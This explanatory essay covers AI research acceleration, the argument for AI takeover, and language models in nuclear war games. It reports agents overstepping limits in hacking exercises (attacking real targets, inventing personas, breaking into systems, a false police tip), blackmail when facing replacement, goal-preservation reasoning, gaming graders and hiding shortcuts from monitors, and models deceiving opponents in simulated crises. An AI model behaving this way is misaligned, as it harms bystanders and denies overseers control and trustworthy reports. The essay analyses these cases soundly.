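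Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the pace of research. Part of AI's progress comes from more chips. If chips and better methods used to contribute equally, doubling the total without adding chips any faster requires methods to improve three times as fast. If methods depend equally on labour and experiments, tripling their pace with the same amount of experimentation takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, but raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner.

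Anthropic's staff say AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but such reports deserve some suspicion. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed just as much.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue against expecting a sudden transformation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* argues that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. The paper builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

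Their main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety. They don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to know which parts of a trial could safely go faster. They also object to defending existing institutions for their own sake, for instance by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. On recursive self-improvement, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks a computer can check and its results on open-ended ones, and doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to research.

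Cotra had argued for the other side four days earlier, without addressing their argument. Hospitals and courts that are slow to adopt AI can't hold back AI research, since an AI company can use a new model in its own work the day it is ready. If the gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Hospitals would then be adapting to AI quite different from that of 2026. Whether people could still control it is a separate question.

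This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow adoption will stop AI from improving, but Kapoor and colleagues don't hold that view. It is weaker support for the claim that the effects would come quickly. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, however intelligent the drug's designer. Cotra could be right that AI would enormously speed up AI research, and Kapoor and colleagues could still be right that medicine would change slowly.

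They do disagree about whether the compounding can continue. METR's evidence that progress has doubled suggests that AI's failures at open-ended research don't matter much today. Perhaps most AI research is engineering, which agents do well, while people still choose the directions. If so, the acceleration should level off once AI has taken over the engineering.

Repeating METR's assessment every few months, with an allowance for growth in chips, would do more to decide this than higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which both sides expect. If Claude's share of the work rose from 26% to 80% and progress stayed at twice its old pace, the bottleneck would be something else, such as experiments or human judgement. If progress rose to four times its old pace without a faster supply of chips, it would be much harder to deny that progress was compounding.

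Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models on more papers. Mixing in human-written papers, without telling the graders which are which, would remove the suspicion of bias. If agents' acceptances rose as quickly as their time horizons, the chasm would be closing. To measure effects outside the laboratory, researchers could track how long drugs take to go from discovery to approval. If that time fell sharply without any change in the rules, it would be evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' view, but if it hardly changed through several generations of much better models, it would support them.

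## From more capable AI to AI that people cannot stop

A machine can outperform people without gaining any power over them. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and IBM could still take it apart afterwards. Even a superintelligence could be a tool that stops when somebody switches it off.

A takeover, in which AI systems gain power over human affairs that people can't take back, therefore needs more than intelligence. The usual argument for expecting one adds five premises:

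1. Some AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended.
2. They can pursue those aims over long periods.
3. Gaining power serves those aims.
4. People fail to notice, or fail to stop them.
5. The result can't be undone.

A system has an aim in this sense if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same outcome when people block the old ones. It doesn't need to have wishes or feelings. Researchers call a model aligned if it "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given" (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

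### Unintended aims and unintended methods

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent also took action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people who urged the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

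The institute had made such behaviour easier by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' safety filters and setting no explicit limits on what agents could do online. In some runs a faulty prompt also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the affair was a stunt to advertise powerful models. That seems unlikely, since the institute's account exposes its own weak monitoring.

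Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, but it pursued the goal the institute had set. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion in September about four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that a configuration error had connected to the internet. The company found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no goals beyond the assigned task. Only the methods were unintended, which is a weaker finding than the first premise seems to require. It may still be enough for the argument, because an agent that will do almost anything to finish an assigned task is dangerous if gaining power would help to finish it.

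A follow-up experiment makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that this would harm a real person. When the researchers also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would cause harm.

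The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, were much milder. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, but the impact was minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the cases were what the company calls "persistence", where Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked it as spam. These cases show that current models are poor at recognising when to stop, but not whether stronger models will stop more reliably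 or just find more ways around restrictions.

Most evidence that AI models pursue aims that conflict with their instructions comes from staged tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025 Claude Opus 4 used blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of test scenarios, typically when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In later case studies by Anthropic, models disobeyed users to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. The researchers designed these situations to provoke misconduct, so the percentages don't measure how often an AI office assistant would use blackmail in a real workplace.

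Anthropic now thinks the blackmail originally came from online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and that newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, some dystopian stories about AI have helped produce the behaviour they describe.

It would also mean better examples can help. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the test results, but not the results of separate audits. A company could easily mistake the second kind of improvement for the first. And good results on fictional dilemmas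 may not carry over to a long hacking task, which is where Mythos 5 went wrong.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety laboratory Apollo Research reports that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, making them harder to train away. Occasional passages of reasoning don't establish that GLM-5.3 could preserve goals in this way, or that a stronger model would try.

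### Hours, days and months

Anthropic's four break-ins each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which fits the time horizons METR has measured. Taking over a country would presumably take months or years, and the agent would have to cope with lost accounts, bills and suspicious people. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up their most ambitious research aims within ten hours, so they would be poorly suited to such a long effort.

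The British exercise suggests that an agent's project could continue after its operator closes the program. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. They all had the same assignment, so this was closer to handing on work than to conspiring, and Anthropic found no coordination in its own four incidents.

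### Why power might serve almost any goal

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different goals call for some of the same means. An AI meant to cure a disease and one meant to win a lawsuit could both use more money and computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and it explains how an AI could resist people without hating them.

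Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a system can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is the better choice for 90% of possible goals. That share rises with the number of outcomes the system can reach by staying on, and having more power means being able to reach more outcomes.

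The obvious weakness is that developers don't pick goals at random. They train models to stop when asked, and a model whose strongest goal is to do so belongs to the other 10%. The theorem also describes a system that finds the best way to reach its goal, while real models learn habits that may be far from optimal for any goal. Turner himself has since warned against treating the theorem as evidence about trained models. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that even an AI with random goals would be less strongly inclined to seek power than people usually assume.

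Seeking power is also risky. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task with the computing power it has and a 95% chance if it steals more, but fails if anyone catches it. Stealing then improves its chances only if the risk of being caught is below about 5%. For most jobs, an agent that cared only about the task would do better to work on it without seeking more power.

That changes if the task is impossible by legitimate means, because the agent then has nothing to lose by cheating, however likely people are to catch it. This may partly explain what happened in the British runs with the faulty prompt. It suggests that companies could lower the risk at little expense by giving agents an acceptable way to report failure and rewarding them for using it.

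Claude gained small amounts of power in the incidents, for example by using other people's login details. It used them for the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to save them for anything else. The larger claim, that a capable AI would seek power over people, is still based on theory.

### Whether anyone would notice

People did stop the British agents. The institute ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise. Philadelphia police learned of the false tip nearly 12 weeks after Claude sent it. One of Anthropic's break-ins took place in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

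These well-documented delays show that people can overlook an agent for months when the damage is small. They are weaker evidence about whether people would overlook an agent that was gathering serious power. None of the agents in these incidents was trying to avoid its developers' oversight, but a more capable one might.

One common defence is to have another AI system read a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that such a monitor would have missed Mythos 5's break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

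Punishing a model for what it writes can weaken this defence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

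Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The test result is good news, but only about one model under test conditions. The attempts to game grading are a small example of Christiano's worry that training teaches models to get high scores instead of helping people. Neither finding shows what a model would do if it were much better at telling when nobody was watching.

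Models are getting better at recognising tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of seven models that never attacked in the replay experiment, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that analysis because it recognised the simulation too often. OpenAI found that some models' reasoning about tests became so elaborate that researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model thought it was in one. Passing a test therefore does little to distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only in tests.

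### Whether people could undo it

UK AISI could shut down its runs because the agents were still on its own machines. That would not work if copies of a model were running on machines nobody could find, or if the AI controlled the police or the army. Even if no AI escaped, hospitals, banks and power grids could come to depend on AI that nobody could replace. A government might then find that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on. The slow adoption that Kapoor and colleagues expect would give people time to make sure manual alternatives remain.

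In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models as of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the report, describes nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm and acknowledges that models can "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. So the safety of current models depends partly on people continuing to monitor them.

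| Premise | Grade of the evidence | More convincing if | Less convincing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended aims | Documented for methods; shown in tests for aims that conflict with instructions | Agents pursued the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks | Good behaviour held up in long, hard tasks that models couldn't recognise as tests |
| Long periods | Documented for hours; argued from theory for months | An agent kept a project going for months and paid its own costs | Better models kept abandoning long, open-ended projects |
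| Power serves the aim | Documented for small gains within a task; otherwise argued from theory | Agents gathered money or computing power that their tasks didn't need | Agents with hard tasks and easy opportunities asked for permission or reported failure |
| Failure to notice or stop | Documented for delays; argued from theory for lasting failure | An agent carried on after people had tried to stop it | Monitors caught nearly all misbehaviour that testers planted |
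| No way back | Argued from theory | Copies ran on machines that investigators couldn't trace | Essential services passed regular drills with their AI switched off |

### Why forecasts of catastrophe differ

Christiano gave no number for the risk of a takeover. According to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk. He called the extinction figure a personal estimate.

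The best-known large surveys are older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, in which different groups received differently worded questions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a 2022 tournament with specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions.

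| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | None | 10% (median) |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.4% (median) |

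If the risk is constant, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while the researchers' 5% over 100 years is about 0.05% a year. His annual figure is therefore about 20 times as high as theirs, although his total is only twice as high. Hubinger's estimate also covers a narrower outcome, since a takeover could leave everyone alive.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. Without a deadline, the researchers' median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% from any AI-related cause, but 10% through loss of control. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, so this looks like the conjunction fallacy again. On the question with the 100-year deadline, the mean answer was about 14%, higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

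People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety, and perhaps more likely to answer surveys about it, which could raise the specialists' figures. The superforecasters' figures could be too low, because their record comes from questions that resolve within a year or two, where predicting little change is usually right.

Discussion doesn't seem to bring sceptics and worried people closer together on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 of each debate for eight weeks (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). At the end, the median estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were still 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried participants. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the medians were 30% and 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful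 enough to cause such outcomes.

A chain of premises also magnifies small disagreements. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated their probabilities at 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened. Their product is about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If one person's estimate is twice another's at each of six steps, their overall estimates differ by a factor of 64, even if neither holds an extreme view about any single step.

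### An AI that starts a war by itself

In the film *WarGames* (1983), the American military hands control of its missiles to a computer. A teenager starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer tries to launch the real missiles to win it. It does this because it has an assigned task and doesn't distinguish a simulation from the real world, not because it hates anyone. That is uncomfortably close to how Mythos 5 behaved in July.

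The film's plot depends on several assumptions that the July incidents don't support. The AI must control weapons or be able to deceive the people who do, those people must fail to override it in time, and the other side must fight back instead of asking what happened. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can easily check the other's systems.

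If the AI wants lasting power, a war must also serve it better than quieter methods. This is hard to believe at present, because AI depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that a major war would destroy. Gaining influence over people who already have power would be safer for it. This objection applies less to an AI that treats the war as a move in an exercise, as in *WarGames*, because it has no plans for afterwards.

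No one has observed an AI starting a war, so the scenario as a whole remains speculative. It would become more plausible if a government let software launch major attacks, or if an AI agent in an exercise got into a real weapons system. Verified human control over every launch would make it less plausible. A war in which officials follow a language model's bad advice would take fewer steps, because the people giving the orders already control the weapons.

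## Language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis

A language model's advice could lead to nuclear war only if the model recommended escalation, a leader followed the recommendation, officers carried out the order, and the rival escalated in response. Models have recommended escalation many times in simulations, but there is much less evidence on whether a leader would follow that advice.

The outcome then depends on people, and on procedures much older than AI. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so the order would probably go through. Retaliation is less automatic, as in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb the missile site if this happened, but he held back, and the two sides reached a deal the next day.

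### What armed forces do with language models

Most of the documented military use of language models is office work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that the American military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and at the end of August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok that can handle sensitive but not classified information. Much of the work they could help with is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, which is very different from advising a president in a crisis.

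Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, write that developers are already building tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. They imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it how to deter an attack. The president might never see the chat window. An aide would ask the model for a summary and some options, and the president would choose from a list it had helped to write.

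Promises of human control don't cover that kind of influence, because a leader could keep such a promise and still do whatever the software suggested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

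Governments are also reluctant to turn the promise into an international rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear weapons state voted for the resolution.

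Four of those opponents had already made the promise, so a vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a government wants machines to launch missiles. The American delegation had objected to a related resolution on military AI because it might lead to centralised global control of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

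### Payne's simulated crises

The best-known evidence that models recommend escalation is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

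On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

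The models deceived each other by signalling one action and taking another. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time. Once it was escalating to the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled.

| Highest levels reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
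| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14% is two attacks and Gemini's 7% is one. Only Gemini's attack was deliberate. GPT-5.2 chose a lower level both times, and a random accident built into the game raised its move to a full attack. A few of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe these attacks as GPT-5.2's choice.

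Headlines have mostly repeated a different number, 95%, which is the share of games in which at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. It is higher than the figure for any one model because either side could reach that level. It may also be slightly too high. Payne gave every action a hidden number and counted anything from 450 upwards as nuclear use, but actions 850 and 950 are threats. He mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic strike without the full consequences of nuclear war, which the rules allowed if nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. Even if all three occurred in separate games with no actual nuclear use, the share would still be 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

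### Deadlines and concessions

GPT-5.2 escalated more often when it had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of six appearances and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six of them. In one of these games, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would win a whole region's mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It ordered a limited nuclear strike, writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and won the game.

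Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have called it a cautious adviser. But Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline. In one scenario, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, the models were told that their regime faced annihilation and that they had to consider every option. The models may have been responding to these descriptions as much as to the deadline.

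Eight of the 30 available actions involved conceding something or withdrawing, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and none of the three models picked any of them in about 650 choices. The most conciliatory move they made was returning to the positions held before the crisis, which happened 45 times. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence without offering the other side anything.

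### How the rules shaped the results

The rules help explain this stubbornness. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. One side's gain was the other's loss, so a side gained nothing by conceding. Payne's scoring cannot represent a deal that leaves both sides better off, such as the one in 1962, when Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret agreement to remove missiles from Turkey.

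The game also rewarded winning regardless of how many people died. Nuclear strikes weakened the armies, but a side that destroyed its opponent's cities could still win on territory. Payne writes that every contest had a decisive winner, though his appendix describes one as a stalemate. In that contest, two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, which most governments would consider a success.

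The accidents in Payne's games only ever escalated the conflict. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. This happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Real mishaps can also reduce violence, as when a message fails to arrive or an officer refuses an order. The accidents are still informative about the models, none of which ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintentional, even though the prompts gave this as an option to consider.

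The 95% figure is therefore not a forecast. The refusal to concede and the change in GPT-5.2 are more interesting, because a model used as a real adviser might have the same failings, and a buyer could test for them.

### Whether war games between machines mean anything

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that people have misunderstood the purpose of war games. Strategists use them to study how humans decide under pressure, so games between language models produce data only about language models. Panda and Reddie also find the escalation unsurprising. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, but express their doubts in private,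 so those doubts are missing from the models' training data.

This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what presidents and generals would do. It is a weaker objection when the question is what a model would advise, since data about models is then exactly what we need. If the explanation about training text is right, it makes the problem worse, because a real adviser would have learned from the same books. (Panda and Reddie also slightly misreport the results. They write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, but that happened in every game, and 95% is the share in which both sides did.)

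Leo Keay makes a different objection in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, arguing that Payne's scenarios are too abstract. He runs his own on specific conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gives the model military doctrine and historical cases. His models usually keep nuclear strikes limited, and the scenarios most often end in stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. He expects AI to help leaders by mapping many possible paths through a crisis, not by predicting which one will happen.

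Keay's article gives no rates, so his results are hard to compare with Payne's. In his simulations, as in Payne's, nuclear weapons tend to appear when a side is about to lose a conventional war, even if its survival as a state isn't at stake. This is worrying because a leader who is losing a war is the one most likely to seek advice.

### One model, three answers

Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2, so comparing the results can show how much the design of the test matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for a single decision on the last turn of a game. The models' side had nuclear weapons, the other side didn't, and launching guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt didn't mention civilians, and it said that the leadership expected to win.

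Jensen and colleagues asked eight models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in various crises. International relations experts wrote the scenarios, and each model answered every question five times.

| Test | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long contest between two nuclear powers | At least once in 64% of appearances |
| Touchent | One last move against a state that can't retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |
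| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer per crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The rows measure slightly different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. Even so, the published figures for GPT-5.2 vary enough that selective citation could make it look either warlike or peaceful. In the multiple-choice test, nuclear threats were more common than nuclear use, making up 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

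Details that should be irrelevant also changed the advice. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and its side was already winning, but never when the same prompt was in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. When Jensen and colleagues put each question about escalation to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others.

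An official could test whether a model's advice is consistent by asking it the same question five times. Answers ranging from a protest to a nuclear threat would show that the advice isn't settled. But consistent advice isn't necessarily safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

### Older experiments and attempts at restraint

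Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Each model played all eight countries in a simulated two-week crisis. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. A version of GPT-4 without training on human feedback escalated most, which suggests that such training helps, although this was only one model.

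Most of these studies lack a human comparison, but in 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models' choices with those of 214 national security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed strongly with the scenario. The models' choices did not differ significantly between a team of pacifists and a team of aggressive sociopaths. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would be slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

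Instructions can make models much more restrained. Elbaum and Panter repeated a simplified version of Rivera's game with a small model that had little safety training. Asking it to write down some ideas for de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a few words can change a small model's behaviour in one game. If models are this sensitive to wording, an aide who wanted a tough answer could also word the instructions to get one.

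In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers took part in a war game at George Mason University against a version of ChatGPT playing Russia, in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the AI kept up the pressure with armed coastguard ships, invented legal claims and staged video, but stayed below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia thought it was too calm to be realistic. The designers had written instructions that penalised escalation, so this result depends on the rules as much as Payne's does.

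### Would a leader follow the advice?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether heads of government defer to a language model during a nuclear crisis. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other jobs and older machines. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed problems when it didn't point them out. They also followed its wrong recommendations when instruments they knew to be completely reliable contradicted it. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

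Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the better informed. An official who has used a chatbot for paperwork for a few months may well be among those who know a little.

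Deference to military computers has killed people. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did, killing both airmen in the jet. A president who was warned of a nuclear attack would have longer to decide, but probably not much more than ten minutes.

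Unlike a fire warning, a language model can give reasons, and a fluent argument may be harder to dismiss than a red light. But a president also has human advisers who can argue back, and presidents often ignore advice. The attachés in the George Mason game, who played against the AI, said its fast replies put them under constant pressure. An adviser that answers in seconds could have the same effect, or it could leave more time to think.

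Deference to a model would also make its good advice more effective. If a frightened leader wanted to strike and the model recommended waiting, it would be better for the leader to defer.

### Petrov and the false alarm

Suppose an early-warning system takes a million readings, and a real attack is under way during only one of them. The system always detects a real attack, but it gives a false alarm once in every ten thousand readings. Over the million readings it will produce one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so each alarm has about a 1% chance of being right.

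Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide on a response. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

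The 1% figure doesn't apply directly to that night, because an attack was more likely than usual. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were terrible. If this tension had made a real attack 100 times more likely, raising the rate to one in ten thousand readings, about half of alarms would have been real. Petrov said decades later that the odds had been 50-50.

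He also had evidence that the warning system didn't use. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Suppose that only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few, compared with half of all false alarms. If a real attack and a false alarm had otherwise seemed equally likely, seeing five missiles would cut the chance of a real attack from 50% to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why his judgement was reasonable as well as brave. The system was also new, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches.

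In the original example, a second alarm from radar would have raised the chance of a real attack from 1% to about 99%, provided the radar also gave false alarms once in ten thousand readings and for unrelated reasons. A language model that reads the satellite data and reports an attack adds no such confirmation, because it repeats whatever mistake the satellite made. Ten aides consulting ten different models would be no better off if all the models had read the same report. The danger is that people may mistake a well-written summary for independent confirmation.

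In Payne's first-strike scenario, the models faced a problem rather like Petrov's, a warning that an enemy attack might be hours away. In one game, Gemini accepted the warning and launched a full attack on the fourth turn. In another, Claude noted that the intelligence it had was "moderate with significant gaps" and warned that acting on it might start the war it was trying to prevent. A language model can therefore reason as Petrov did, but nobody has shown that it would do so every time.

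### What evidence from real use could show

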